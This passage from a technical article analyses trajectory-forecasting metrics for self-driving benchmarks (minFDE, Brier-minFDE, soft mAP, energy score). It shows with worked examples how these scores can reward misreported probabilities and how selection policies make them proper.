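| 20 | 51% | under 0.001 | 0.002 | under 0.001 |

Each of the other two forecasters always returns the same path, so its error doesn't depend on $K$. The error stays at 2.40 m for the main-branch forecaster and 3.36 m for the mean path.

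At $K=6$, the even sampler has the lowest best-of-$K$ error of the four, less than half that of the honest sampler, although it ranks last on averaged error. It overtakes the honest sampler between $K=3$ and $K=4$, even though the forecasts themselves do not change. It does better because a sixth sample on the main branch barely reduces the error once five are already there, while a second sample on the other branch still helps.

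The distortion is larger when one branch is rare. If only 5% of cars turn off, the forecaster with the best expected score puts 36% of its samples on the turn at $K=6$ and 46% at $K=20$. A planner that treated those shares as probabilities would brake for many cars that would not turn.

The result for $K=2$ follows from the fact that the smaller of two numbers is their average minus half their difference. At the fork, the difference between the two samples' errors equals the distance between the samples, so the expected minFDE is the average error minus half the average distance between samples, which is the energy score. But $K=2$ isn't a safe choice in general. With three branches whose ends are all equally far apart, taken with probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%, reporting about 71%, 14% and 14% gives the best expected minFDE at $K=2$.

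As $K$ grows, the error goes to zero for the honest sampler, the even sampler and every other forecaster whose samples can land wherever the truth can. Shahroudi and colleagues prove this, and it still holds if the evaluator averages a fixed number of the closest samples instead of taking just one. For example, if a forecaster can only narrow a pedestrian's final position to a square of 10 by 10 metres and scatters its samples evenly over it, the nearest of 20 samples is about 1.1 m from the truth. With 2,000 samples, the nearest is about 0.11 m away, which would look like an excellent minFDE to anyone who overlooked $K$.

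### The square-root theorem

Most futures cover a continuous range of outcomes rather than two exact endpoints. For example, a car's position in four seconds can lie anywhere along a stretch of road. How should the K samples be spread over that stretch to minimize the expected best-of-K error?

Thiede and Brahma answer this for large $K$. Their theorem states that the density with the lowest expected best-of-K error is approximately the square root of the true density, rescaled so that it adds up to one. The proof divides a line into many small bins. Let $g_i$ be the true probability of bin $i$ and $f_i$ the share of samples that the forecaster puts there. The bin then holds about $Kf_i$ samples, and the distance from a point in the bin to the nearest of them is proportional to $1/(Kf_i)$. The expected error is proportional to

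$$\sum_i \frac{g_i}{K f_i}.$$

At the minimum, moving a little probability from one bin to another cannot improve the score, so $g_i/f_i^2$ must be the same in every bin, which makes $f_i$ proportional to $\sqrt{g_i}$. A place nine times as likely as another gets only three times as many samples. The square root of a Gaussian density is proportional to a Gaussian with a standard deviation 41% larger, so when the true distribution is Gaussian, the best-scoring forecast overstates the standard deviation by 41%.

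They checked the result by simulation, drawing 50,000 outcomes from a standard Gaussian as the true distribution. Each candidate forecast was that Gaussian's density raised to a different power and rescaled, represented by 256 samples. Over 100 repetitions, the average error was lowest at a power of 0.5, to within the precision of their search. No network was involved, so the simulation tests only the arithmetic of the metric.

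To test whether training also reaches this result, they trained a small network with $K=128$ on a toy problem in which each input had two likely outcomes. The distribution it learned was visibly too wide. Squaring that distribution, which undoes a square root, cut its Jensen–Shannon divergence from the truth (a measure of mismatch that is zero for identical distributions) from 0.128 to 0.019. Training tended to get stuck with the outer outcomes badly predicted unless they started with a small $K$ and raised it gradually.

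Thiede and Brahma applied the same correction to real traffic. They trained a network with $K=100$ on NGSIM, 45 minutes of vehicle tracks from half a kilometre of the I-80 motorway, to predict three positions over 4.8 seconds. From 1,000 samples they estimated the density of a car's position at each step, then raised it to the power that gave the actual positions the highest average log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened). The best powers were 1.88, 2.12 and 2.12 for the three steps, and 2.00 for all steps together. On held-out test data, the correction raised the log-likelihood from −5.48 to −5.28, from −5.46 to −5.13 and from −5.50 to −5.12. If these are natural logarithms, the last gain means that the actual position received nearly one and a half times as much probability as before.

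For pedestrians, Thiede and Brahma tested the published Social GAN model on the Zara 1 scene, which has 489 recorded walks. At the first step the best power was 2.50, and the log-likelihood improved from −5.57 to −5.24. At the second step the best power was 1.63, and the improvement was smaller, from −5.87 to −5.77. From the third step on, the correction failed because the best power fell below 1, which meant the forecasts needed widening rather than sharpening. It also failed on the harder pedestrian scenes. Thiede and Brahma suspect that too many people ended up where Social GAN had put very little probability. The theorem describes the best possible forecaster under this loss, and a trained network can be far from that. Social GAN was also trained with a second, adversarial loss, which pulls its forecasts towards the true distribution and away from the square root.

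### More than one dimension

The theorem is narrower than its usual summary. The published proof covers one dimension, and Thiede and Brahma add that it carries over to any number of dimensions if the distance to the nearest of $K$ samples shrinks as $1/K$. That condition holds on a line but not on a plane, where a small disc of radius $r$ around the truth has an area proportional to $r^2$, so quadrupling the number of samples only halves the distance to the nearest.

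In $d$ dimensions, the nearest sample to a point $x$ lies at a distance proportional to $(Kf(x))^{-1/d}$, where $f$ is the forecaster's density. If $g$ is the true density, the expected error is proportional to

$$\int g(x)\,f(x)^{-1/d}\,dx,$$

and the same balancing argument gives

$$f(x)\;\propto\; g(x)^{d/(d+1)}.$$

The exponent is 1/2 on a line and 2/3 on a plane, and it approaches 1 as the number of dimensions $d$ grows. This agrees with Zador's theorem, a classical result about the best way to represent a distribution by a limited number of points. *Optimal random quantisers for spherically symmetric distributions* (Pronzato and Zhigljavsky, 2026) states the theorem for distance raised to any power $s$, which gives an exponent of $d/(d+s)$. For squared distance on a plane, this is 2/4, or 1/2, so the square-root theorem holds for an endpoint if the evaluator squares the error.

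For minFDE, which measures unsquared distance on a plane, the best-scoring version of a Gaussian forecast is about 22% too wide instead of 41%. With many samples, the Gaussian with the correct width has an expected minFDE about 9% higher than the widened one. This gives a modest incentive to overstate uncertainty, far smaller than the even sampler's advantage at the fork, but the leading pedestrian models score so closely that it could easily decide a ranking.

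The highway result also agrees less well with the corrected exponent. Undoing a power of 2/3 requires raising the density to the power 1.5, but an exponent of 2.00 fit the data best. The network's forecasts may have been too wide for other reasons, and the match with the one-dimensional theorem may be partly luck.

Thiede and Brahma's simulation results conflict more sharply with the formula, at least in the limit of large $K$. They repeated the search for the best power with a ten-dimensional Gaussian and reported that it was close to 0.5 even for small $K$. They concluded that the metric favours wide forecasts more strongly in higher dimensions. For very large $K$, the formula gives 10/11, or about 0.91.

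Work on random quantization, which studies how well randomly drawn points represent a distribution, also contradicts the ten-dimensional simulation for small $K$. Pronzato and Zhigljavsky show that in high dimensions the limit is accurate only for astronomically large numbers of points, and that with fewer points the best random points lie closer to the centre than the truth does. Ten dimensions contain so many directions that a random sample almost never points the right way, and a sample far out in the wrong direction is worse than one near the middle. Their exact result for squared distance gives the best radius if all the points lie on a sphere. For 512 points in ten dimensions, the largest case in Thiede and Brahma's plot, this radius is about 80% of the average distance between an outcome and the centre. A forecast narrower than the truth corresponds to a power above 1. So the best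 power in ten dimensions should start above 1 and fall towards 0.91 as $K$ grows, without coming near 0.5, and the simulation is probably wrong. Thiede and Brahma describe it in only a few sentences, too few to find the mistake.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models*, studied the same minimum as a way to fit traffic simulators. For squared distance, they derive a limit that matches Zador's, in which the best spread is $\sqrt{1+2/d}$ times the true one. In one dimension that is 1.73, and their numerical optimum was also 1.73 with 10,000 to 100,000 samples. With far fewer samples the best spread was smaller, at 0.55 times the true one with 2 samples, 0.95 with 5, 1.275 with 20 and 1.325 with 100. A forecaster can therefore improve its best-of-2 score by understating its uncertainty and its best-of-20 score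 by overstating it.

They also saw the effect in simulated driving. Their simulator produced paths of a car following another, with a known amount of random noise in the acceleration. They tried to recover that amount by choosing the value whose closest run out of 500 best matched an observed path. The true noise intensity was 0.47, and the median estimate was 0.185. An underestimate is expected for paths with many time steps, but scoring only the closest run doesn't explain the whole gap. Fitting with the energy score also gave a low estimate, 0.382, because one observed path carries limited information.

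It is hard to say whether a typical minADE$_{20}$ favours forecasts that are too narrow or too wide. A 12-step pedestrian forecast has 24 dimensions, which would favour forecasts that are too narrow. But most of the variation between walks comes from speed and direction, so the effective number of dimensions may be closer to two or three. Shahroudi and colleagues likewise note in their slides that the variety loss can make a forecast either too sharp or not sharp enough, depending on $K$ and the number of dimensions.

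### Random samples and placed paths

So far the $K$ paths have been independent random draws. Many forecasters are instead trained to output a fixed list of paths, such as the six that entrants submit to the Waymo challenge. The formulas for minADE and minFDE are the same, but the scores mean something different.

At the fork, a forecaster that places one of its two paths on each branch has a minFDE of zero, whatever the branch probabilities. A forecaster that draws $K=2$ samples from those probabilities averages 1.68 m, because both samples land on the same branch 58% of the time. The two forecasters may have the same information about the junction.

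The advantage is smaller when the future is continuous. If the truth is equally likely to be anywhere in a large area, and the $K$ points form a square grid, the average distance to the nearest point is 23% less than with $K$ random points, and a sampler needs about 70% more points to match the grid. This relative gap doesn't close as $K$ grows because, as *Representation Gap* (2026) notes, the errors of random and optimally placed points shrink at the same rate. When the truth isn't uniform, a sampler that draws from the true distribution is also at a disadvantage because, according to *Optimal Quantization via Dynamics* (2018), it doesn't distribute points in the proportions that give the lowest error.

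Winner-takes-all training, which is the variety loss applied to a fixed set of $K$ outputs, teaches networks where to place paths. For each example, training corrects only the output closest to the truth. Letzelter, Perera and colleagues (2024), in *Winner-takes-all learners are geometry-aware conditional density estimators*, describe how the outputs divide the possible futures into regions called Voronoi cells, each containing the futures closest to one output. With squared error, each output ends up at the average of the outcomes in its cell. The outputs summarise the distribution by covering it, but the number of outputs in an area is a poor guide to how likely the futures there are.

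In one test case, Letzelter and colleagues trained a network with 20 outputs on a square divided into four quarters, one of which contained a narrow peak. The peak held 30% of the probability for one of the inputs they show and 45% for another, but a single output represented it in both cases. Counting outputs as if they were samples would have given the peak 5%. They therefore use networks that also learn a score for each output, an estimate of the probability in its cell.

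Points can be placed so that counting them gives the right probabilities. *Asymptotics for Optimal Empirical Quantization of Measures* (2024) requires each point to represent an equal share of the probability, and argues that the best locations then follow the true density, without flattening it. The best-of-K error doesn't impose this requirement, so minimizing it need not produce such points.

A results table therefore does not fairly compare a generative model sampled 20 times with a network that learned to place 20 paths. The network has an advantage unrelated to how well it models traffic. Drawing thousands of samples from the generative model and choosing which $K$ to submit can remove much of that advantage, but the score then depends on the selection procedure as well as the model.

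### The case for the metric as a test of coverage

The best-of-K error is still useful. When a self-driving car is about to pull out, its planner needs to account for the possibility that the oncoming van turns across its path, and it matters less whether the forecaster gave that 20% or 35%. The planner can use the forecast to prepare for the turn if one of the six predicted paths shows it, but adjusting the probabilities won't help if none does. minFDE measures whether any predicted path ended close to where the van actually went, and it can be computed from recordings that contain only one future.

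The fork example supports this reading. With two or more samples, the best-of-K error ranks both forecasters that include the second branch above the two that ignore or blur it, whereas the averaged, mean-path and top-path errors don't. But $K$ must be small, because a forecaster needs some judgement to cover the plausible futures with six paths and almost none with 2,000.

A coverage test has the weakness that the other $K-1$ paths don't affect the score. A forecaster that returns one good path and five that run through buildings could have the same minFDE as one that returns six sensible paths. *CRITERIA* (Chen, Pourkeshavarz and Rasouli, 2023) illustrates this with two driving scenes, each with two sets of predictions that have the same minFDE. In the first scene, one set contains paths that no law-abiding driver could take. In the second, one set covers a wider range of manoeuvres than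 the other.

They then tested several models on the Argoverse data, with a horizon of 3 seconds. Besides the minimum errors, they measured how varied the paths were and the share that passed three checks: staying on the road, pointing less than 90 degrees away from the lane's direction, and keeping acceleration within the range of normal driving. HiVT, the most accurate model, did not have the most varied paths or the largest share that passed. TNT was the least accurate, with a minFDE of 1.73 m against 1.08 m for LaneGCN, but 86% of its paths passed, compared with 83% of LaneGCN's. These percentages give more weight to scenes that were difficult for the models. The three-point difference is small, but about one in six of LaneGCN's paths failed, which its minFDE did not show. A planner that treats every predicted path as a real possibility would have to avoid those too, and might brake for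 a car wrongly predicted to swerve into its lane.

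## Benchmark scores that use confidences

A planner can discount an implausible path if the forecaster gives it a low confidence. Plain minFDE ignores confidence, so it doesn't penalize a forecaster for giving only 1% to the path the car took. Argoverse 2 and Waymo, the two large driving benchmarks, require six paths per agent with a confidence for each, and they rank entrants by scores that depend on those confidences. These scores reward finding the right path and giving it some confidence, but they mostly don't reward confidences that match the forecaster's own probability estimates.

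### Miss rate

The miss rate is the share of agents for which none of the K paths ends close enough to the true endpoint. It also ignores confidences, but Waymo's main score builds on it. Argoverse 2 sets the limit at 2 m. Wilson and colleagues' December 2022 snapshot of the Argoverse 2 leaderboard has six entries, with miss rates of 17% to 22% for six paths and 59% to 64% for a single path.

Waymo counts a forecast as a hit if it falls inside a rectangle aligned with the agent's direction of travel. Waymo's *Motion Prediction*, the rules of its forecasting challenge, bases the rectangle's size on the agent's initial speed. For a car that starts at more than 11 m/s, an 8-second forecast must be within 3 m sideways and 6 m lengthwise of the car's true position. Below 1.4 m/s both limits are half as large, and between the two speeds they grow steadily. A forecast for a fast car can therefore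 be 4 m off lengthwise and still be a hit, but not 4 m off sideways.

A fixed limit keeps a few very large errors from dominating the average, but the result can depend heavily on the limit chosen. At the fork, the mean path ends 2.4 m from the main branch, so the mean path's miss rate is 100% under the Argoverse rule. With a limit of 2.5 m, its miss rate would be 30%, the same as for the forecaster that always predicts the main branch.

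The miss rate also rewards a different placement of the paths than minFDE does. Suppose a forecaster may submit two paths. With probability 95% the car ends somewhere on a 4 m stretch of the main road, with every point equally likely, and with probability 5% it ends on a side road, 8 m from the middle of that stretch. The forecaster has two sensible options:

| Placement of the two paths | Miss rate (2 m) | minFDE |
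|---|---|---|
| Middle of the stretch, and the side road | **0%** | 0.95 m |
| Both on the stretch, 1 m either side of its middle | 5% | **0.88 m** |

Placing the second path on the stretch where the car will probably be is better for minFDE because it makes the forecast there more precise, but miss rate favors covering the side road, since the middle path is already close enough to every point on the stretch to avoid a miss.

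### Brier-minFDE

Argoverse 2 ranks its entrants by Brier-minFDE. The evaluator finds the path whose endpoint came closest to the truth, measures its error in metres, and adds a penalty that depends on the confidence $p_c$ of that path:

$$\text{Brier-minFDE}=\lVert x^{c}_T-y_T\rVert+(1-p_c)^2.$$

If the closest path ends 1.3 m from the truth and has a confidence of 0.25, the score is 1.3 + (1 − 0.25)² ≈ 1.86. The penalty is a unitless number between 0 and 1, but the formula adds it to metres. Lowering the confidence from 1 to 0 therefore raises the score as much as one more metre of endpoint error, which seems arbitrary.

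Subtracting an entrant's minFDE from its Brier-minFDE gives its average penalty, which is between 0.53 and 0.65 for the six entries in Wilson and colleagues' snapshot. A model that gave each of its six paths a confidence of 1/6 would have a penalty of (5/6)² ≈ 0.69, so the lowest penalty in the snapshot is only about 0.16 lower. Such small gains can still affect rankings because entrants' scores are close. BANet won the 2022 challenge because of its confidences, with a Brier-minFDE of 1.92 against 1.96 for GANet, although GANet had the lower minFDE (1.34 m against 1.36 m) and miss rate (17% against 19%).

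The penalty can also shrink a model's lead. The model in *LANet* (Rahman, Choi and Min, 2025) has a minFDE 1.4 cm lower than that of its closest rival, QCNet. But its average penalty is slightly higher (0.624 against 0.617), so its lead in Brier-minFDE is only half as large (1.900 against 1.907).

At the fork, Brier-minFDE rewards honest confidences. A forecaster that submits one path on each branch has no endpoint error, so its score is just the confidence penalty. With only two branches, that penalty equals the Brier score described earlier, so honest confidences again average 0.21 and an even split averages 0.25. The full Brier score adds up the squared gaps for all branches, but two branches always have equal gaps, so counting only one doesn't change which confidences score best.

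With three branches this no longer works. Suppose a car takes them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and that the forecaster has placed a path exactly on each. Honest confidences cost on average

$$0.6\times0.4^2+0.3\times0.7^2+0.1\times0.9^2=0.324.$$

If the forecaster reports 2/3, 1/3 and 0 instead, the cost is

$$0.6\times\left(\tfrac13\right)^2+0.3\times\left(\tfrac23\right)^2+0.1\times1^2=0.300.$$

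A forecaster therefore gets the best possible score by claiming that the rare branch is impossible. The full Brier score, which also penalizes confidence in branches the car did not take, is 0.540 for the honest report and 0.556 for the false one, so the honest report again gets the better (lower) score.

Adding a little confidence to a branch lowers its contribution to the expected penalty by an amount proportional to $q(1-p)$, where $q$ is the branch's true probability and $p$ its current confidence. This product is at most 0.1 for the 10% branch. It is 0.2 for each of the other two when they split all the confidence optimally, so the best report gives the rare branch none. In general, if the other two branches have probabilities $a$ and $b$, the best report gives the third branch no confidence whenever its probability is below $ab/(a+b)$. If the two main branches are equally likely, this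 threshold is 20%.

The false report keeps the third path in the list, because removing it would add metres of endpoint error whenever a car went that way. But a planner that weights each path by its confidence would ignore it. It isn't clear how often entrants misreport confidences this way. Rahman and colleagues train their model's confidences by likelihood, which favours honest ones, and others probably do much the same. A team could still improve its score a little by adjusting the confidences after training.

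### The logarithmic penalty and its cap

An older version of the score, often written p-minFDE, uses a logarithm. Wang and colleagues give the formula as

$$\text{p-minFDE}=\lVert x^{c}_T-y_T\rVert+\min(-\log p_c,\,-\log 0.05).$$

Without the cap, the penalty would encourage honest confidences for any number of branches, even though it too depends only on the closest path's confidence. The logarithm is essentially the only penalty with this property. But it becomes infinite if a car takes a branch that was given zero confidence, and a single such case would ruin an entrant's average. The cap prevents this by limiting the penalty to −log 0.05, or about 3.0.

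The cap also removes the reason to report small probabilities. If a car takes a branch that had a probability of 4%, the forecaster gets the maximum penalty of 3.0 whether it reported 4% or zero. It can therefore lower its penalty on the other branches by reporting zero and moving the 4% to them.

The incentive extends well above 5%. With a true probability $q$ for the rare branch, reporting zero and scaling up the rest beats honesty whenever

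$$q\,(\log q-\log 0.05)<-(1-q)\log(1-q),$$

which holds for $q$ up to about 12.7%. The 10% branch in the example is within that range, so the same false report wins under this score too.

Wang and colleagues also describe a probabilistic miss rate, which charges 1 for a miss and $1-p_c$ for a hit. Since the charge isn't squared, the best report puts all the confidence on the likeliest branch. These are the expected costs of three reports in the three-branch example, where every path is exactly on its branch:

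| Score | Honest (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | Rare branch dropped (2/3, 1/3, 0) | Likeliest only (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier penalty, closest path only | 0.324 | **0.300** | 0.400 |
| Full Brier score | **0.540** | 0.556 | 0.800 |
| Log penalty with cap | 0.898 | **0.872** | 1.198 |
| Log penalty without cap | **0.898** | infinite | infinite |
| Probabilistic miss rate | 0.540 | 0.500 | **0.400** |

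### Mean average precision

Waymo ranks entrants by soft mAP, a form of mean average precision, and uses the miss rate as a secondary measure. Soft mAP is averaged over agent types and over forecasts at 3, 5 and 8 seconds. Waymo's *Interaction Prediction*, the rules for a challenge on pairs of agents, uses the same ranking.

Mean average precision comes from object detection, where a program marks objects in an image and says how sure it is of each. For trajectories the calculation has five steps:

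1. Sort the agents into eight groups by the shape of the path they actually took: straight, straight-left, straight-right, left, right, left U-turn, right U-turn or stationary.
2. Within a group, put all the predicted paths for all the agents into one list, with the most confident first.
3. Check each path against the miss-rate rectangle. A path outside it is a false positive. For each agent, only the most confident path inside it is a true positive.
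4. Go down the list and calculate two numbers at each point. Precision is the share of paths so far that are true positives, and recall is the share of agents for which the list has already produced a true positive. The average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall.
5. Average the result over the groups.

Plain mAP counts a second path inside the same agent's rectangle as a false positive, while soft mAP ignores it.

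Take a group of two cars, each with three predicted paths. Car A's have confidences 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, and the first two are inside its rectangle. Car B's have 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, and only the middle one is inside. The top of the list looks like this:

| Path | Inside the rectangle? | Recall | Precision, plain | Precision, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 0.50 | Yes | 1/2 | 1/1 | 1/1 |
| B, 0.45 | No | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
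| A, 0.40 | Yes, a second time | 1/2 | 1/3 | skipped |
| B, 0.35 | Yes | 2/2 | 2/4 | 2/3 |

The two paths below these don't affect the average precision, since recall is already complete. Each car contributes half of the recall, so the average precision is (1 + 1/2) / 2 = 0.75 in the plain version and (1 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.83 in the soft one.

Unlike minFDE, mAP penalizes confident wrong paths. With the Waymo dataset's baseline model, minADE kept falling as the number of predicted paths grew, but mAP peaked at three paths for 3- and 5-second forecasts and at six for 8-second forecasts.

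mAP depends only on how the confidences rank the predictions. Halving or squaring every confidence leaves the score unchanged, so a forecaster can have an excellent mAP with confidences that are far from the true probabilities. Waymo states that it uses only the relative ranking and doesn't require the confidences to sum to 1. Some other benchmarks do, including Yandex Research's *Vehicle Motion Prediction*, which also requires them to be non-negative. Confidences that meet these requirements can still be wrong. One of the Yandex scores is a confidence-weighted FDE, which rewards putting everything on the main branch at the fork, just as the averaged error does.

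The mAP doesn't always reward the right order either, because it averages over groups. Suppose 100 cars reach the fork, where 70 go straight and 30 turn. Another 1,000 cars go straight on an ordinary road, and the forecaster predicts each of them correctly with a confidence of 0.99. If its confidences at the fork are honest, 0.7 for going straight and 0.3 for turning, the average precision is 1 for the straight group. It is only 0.5 for the turning group, because every car's wrong path ranks above its right one. The mAP is the mean of the two, 0.75.

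If the forecaster swaps its confidences at the fork, claiming a 70% chance of turning, the turning group's score rises to 1. The straight group's score falls only to 0.996, because the 1,000 easy cars outweigh the 70 from the fork. The mAP is now 0.998, much higher than the forecaster would get by reporting its real estimates. The effect depends on the sizes of the groups. If there were also 1,000 easy turns, the honest confidences would score higher. Waymo's grouping sensibly aims to keep rare manoeuvres such as U-turns from disappearing in the average, but it also gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate how likely those manoeuvres are.

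These are the scores at the fork if each forecaster submits its paths once, with confidences equal to the shares of its samples. For the mAP, the 100 cars at the fork are the only ones:

| Forecaster | Miss rate (2 m) | Brier-minFDE | p-minFDE | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest sampler | **0%** | **0.21** | **0.61** | **0.75** |
| Mean path | 100% | 3.36 | 3.36 | 0 |
| Main branch only | 30% | 2.40 | 2.40 | 0.50 |
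| Even sampler | **0%** | 0.25 | 0.69 | about 0.50 |

The honest sampler ranks first or ties for first in every column, which it didn't do on averaged error or on the best of six random samples. The even sampler's mAP assumes that paths with equal confidence appear in random order. However, the fork has only two branches, so this test doesn't reveal the flaw in Brier-minFDE.

### Models built for one kind of score

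Knoche and colleagues argue that distance scores such as minFDE and window scores such as soft mAP reward opposite behaviour, as in the example with the side road. A forecaster does better on distance scores by concentrating its paths where the agent will probably be, even if some are nearly redundant, and better on window scores by spreading them out, because a second path in the same window gains nothing.

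They find that model designers have adapted to whichever score their benchmark uses. Those who are ranked by distance error often output exactly six paths and correct only the closest one during training, because minFDE scores only the closest path. Others sample many paths and reduce them to six by k-means clustering, which minimises the squared distance from each path to its nearest cluster centre.

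Models entered in the Waymo benchmark commonly output 64 candidate paths and then discard any that are too close to a more confident one. Some increase the minimum spacing with the length of the path, as Waymo's rectangle grows with speed. ModeSeq uses that rectangle during training to decide which path counts as a match.

Some teams train separate models for the two kinds of score. On the Waymo test set, the end-to-end version of the IMPACT model has a better minFDE than the standard version (1.05 m against 1.15 m) but a worse soft mAP (0.443 against 0.472). When a new model beats an old one on one of these scores, it is hard to tell whether it predicts traffic better or just suits the metric better.

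### Choosing the paths after the forecast

Knoche and colleagues train for a good predictive distribution and choose the paths for each metric afterwards. They retrained DONUT, a model originally trained by correcting only the closest of its six paths, to give the actual positions a high likelihood. One version gives each of the distribution's six components a single weight for the whole forecast, and the other lets the weights change at every time step.

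A fixed procedure, called a policy, then turns the distribution into the six paths that should score best on a given metric if the distribution is right. The distance policy adjusts endpoints step by step, as in the discussion of single paths, but with six endpoints.

The window policy draws 3,000 possible endpoints from the distribution and treats each in turn as the true endpoint, with a window around it. It picks the endpoint that lies in the most windows, removes those windows, and repeats this until it has six endpoints. The confidence of each pick is the share of all 3,000 windows that it removes. At the fork, the first pick is on the main branch with a confidence of about 0.7, the second is on the other branch with about 0.3, and the remaining four have no windows left to cover.

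On the Waymo test set, the same model with the same weights had these results:

| Policy | Soft mAP | Miss rate | minFDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window | **0.502** | **9.0%** | 1.33 m |
| Distance | 0.165 | 12.0% | **1.03 m** |

Both bold scores in this trade-off are better than those of every model in the comparison, which left out models that used extra training data or laser-scanner input. The best earlier soft mAP was 0.480, from a combination of several models, and the best earlier minFDE was 1.05 m. How the six paths are chosen affects the scores far more than which leading model is used. Under the distance policy, the soft mAP falls by two thirds although the miss rate rises by only three percentage points, so most of that fall probably comes from the confidences, which the distance policy is not designed to get right.

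They also compared three ways of training the model on the Waymo validation set, first scoring the six paths that the model itself produced and then applying the policies:

| Training | minFDE, own paths | minFDE, distance policy | Soft mAP, own paths | Soft mAP, window policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest path only | **1.052 m** | 1.082 m | 0.343 | 0.476 |
| Likelihood, fixed weights | 1.087 m | 1.037 m | 0.340 | 0.492 |
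| Likelihood, weights per step | 1.224 m | **1.020 m** | **0.360** | **0.508** |

The distance policy improves minFDE for both likelihood-trained versions and worsens it for the version trained only on the closest path. That version placed its six paths well, but the distribution around them described poorly where cars go, and the policy relied on that distribution. The policy also reverses the ranking of the three models. The likelihood model with per-step weights has the worst minFDE when the models are scored on their own paths, and the best after the policy is applied.

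In one of their illustrations, a car could go straight, turn right or, less probably, turn left. The model trained on the closest path puts all six components on the two more likely manoeuvres and makes them very wide to allow for the left turn. This misrepresents the uncertainty because it gives probability to places between the roads.

The policies exposed a similar problem in QCNet, where the distance policy raised one version's minFDE from 1.34 to 2.96 m. Knoche and colleagues attribute this to QCNet orienting its uncertainty along the car's last observed heading. On a bend, that direction soon stops matching the road, so the model predicts a rounder and wider area, and the policy spreads its endpoints across it. The same policy lowered minFDE from 1.24 to 1.06 m for MTR, another published model.

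The policies choose endpoints separately for 3, 5 and 8 seconds and then join those of equal rank, so a car may not be able to drive the resulting paths. This doesn't affect the score, but it makes the paths useless to a planner. The results come only from Waymo data, and early experiments on Argoverse 2 suggested that the version with separate weights for each step overfits there, learning peculiarities of the training data.

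### Why this makes an accuracy score proper

A policy can make even minFDE, which rewards samplers for misreporting, into a proper score. Let $L(a,y)$ be the error when the submitted set of paths is $a$ and the outcome is $y$. Let $a_F$ be the set with the lowest expected error if outcomes follow the distribution $F$. The forecaster now hands over $F$ itself, the evaluator works out $a_F$, and the score is $S(F,y)=L(a_F,y)$. If outcomes really follow $G$, then

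$$\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim G}\,L(a_G,Y)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim G}\,L(a_F,Y)\qquad\text{for every } F,$$

because $a_G$ is by definition the best set for outcomes from $G$. This is exactly the condition for a proper score. A forecaster that reports something other than its belief only causes the evaluator to choose paths that it expects to do worse. The proof is the same as for scoring a single summary such as the spatial median, with six paths in place of one.

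Applying the argument to Brier-minFDE would fix that score too. In the three-branch example, an honest forecaster would report 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a policy for Brier-minFDE would convert these to 2/3, 1/3 and 0 before scoring. The forecaster would get the better score of 0.300 without misreporting its probabilities, and a planner could still use the original ones.

The resulting score is not strictly proper, because different distributions can lead to the same six paths. At the fork, the best set for minFDE has at least one path on each branch whether the forecaster believes in 70/30, 50/50 or 99/1, so all three get a perfect score of zero. The even sampler beat the honest one on six random samples but only ties with it under the policy. The forecaster therefore has no reason to misreport the odds, but also gains nothing by getting them right. Brier-minFDE with a policy would separate the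 two samplers but would still miss some differences. For example, probabilities of 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04 also become 2/3, 1/3 and 0.

The guarantee is weaker still for soft mAP. The proof only covers scores that are averages over agents, but average precision depends on how the paths of all the agents in a group rank against one another. Knoche and colleagues therefore call their window policy a heuristic, and it doesn't account for Waymo's groups. Even with a perfect distribution, a different choice of confidences might score higher.

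## Scoring the whole distribution: energy score and likelihood

A policy that picks six paths makes minFDE proper, but very different forecasts can still tie, because six paths keep only part of the distribution. A strictly proper score has to use all of it. The energy score does this with nothing more than samples. It takes the averaged error and subtracts half the average distance between the samples:

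$$\text{ES}(F,y)=\mathbb{E}\lVert X-y\rVert-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X-X'\rVert,$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast $F$. As Zhou and colleagues point out, the averaged error is exactly the first term, so the second term is all that it lacks.

If the forecast is right, then $X$, $X'$ and the outcome are three draws from the same distribution, so the two average distances are equal and the score is half the average error. If the score subtracted the whole average distance between $X$ and $X'$ instead of half, a forecaster could improve it without limit by spreading the samples more widely.

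At the last step of the fork, the terms are (in metres):

| Forecaster | Averaged FDE | Half the distance between samples | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest sampler | 3.36 | 1.68 | **1.68** |
| Even sampler | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Main branch only | 2.40 | 0 | 2.40 |
| Mean path | 3.36 | 0 | 3.36 |

A forecaster that puts a share $p$ of its samples on the main branch has an energy score of $1.68+8(p-0.7)^2$, which is lowest when $p$ equals the true share, 0.7. For the two forecasters that always return the same path, the spread term is zero, so their energy score equals their FDE.

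The energy score also removes the penalty for honest sampling when the future is Gaussian. On a plane, with standard deviation $s$ in each direction, the honest sampler has an average error of $1.77s$ but an energy score of $0.89s$, while the point forecast at the centre scores $1.25s$ on both measures.

### Why the honest report wins

Gneiting and Raftery introduced the energy score in 2007, in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, as an extension of an older score for single numbers, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). If $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most $z$, the CRPS is

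$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=\int\big(F(z)-\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}\big)^2dz=\mathbb{E}|X-y|-\tfrac12\mathbb{E}|X-X'|,$$

where $\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}$ is 1 if the outcome is at most $z$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose $z$ is a point along a road. "Will the car stop short of $z$?" is a yes-or-no question, and the squared gap is the Brier score for the forecaster's answer. The CRPS adds up these Brier scores over every point on the road. Honest answers are best for each question, so they are best for the total. At the fork, each of the 8 metres between the branch ends contributes the honest Brier score of 0.21, and 8 × 0.21 = 1.68.

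Projections extend the argument from a line to a plane. A vector's length in the plane is $\pi/2$ times the average length of its projection onto a line, taken over all directions. The energy score in the plane is therefore $\pi/2$ times the average CRPS of the projected forecast. Two different distributions have different projections in some direction and in the directions close to it, so a forecast that differs from the true distribution has a strictly worse expected score. The same argument works in any number of dimensions, with a different constant.

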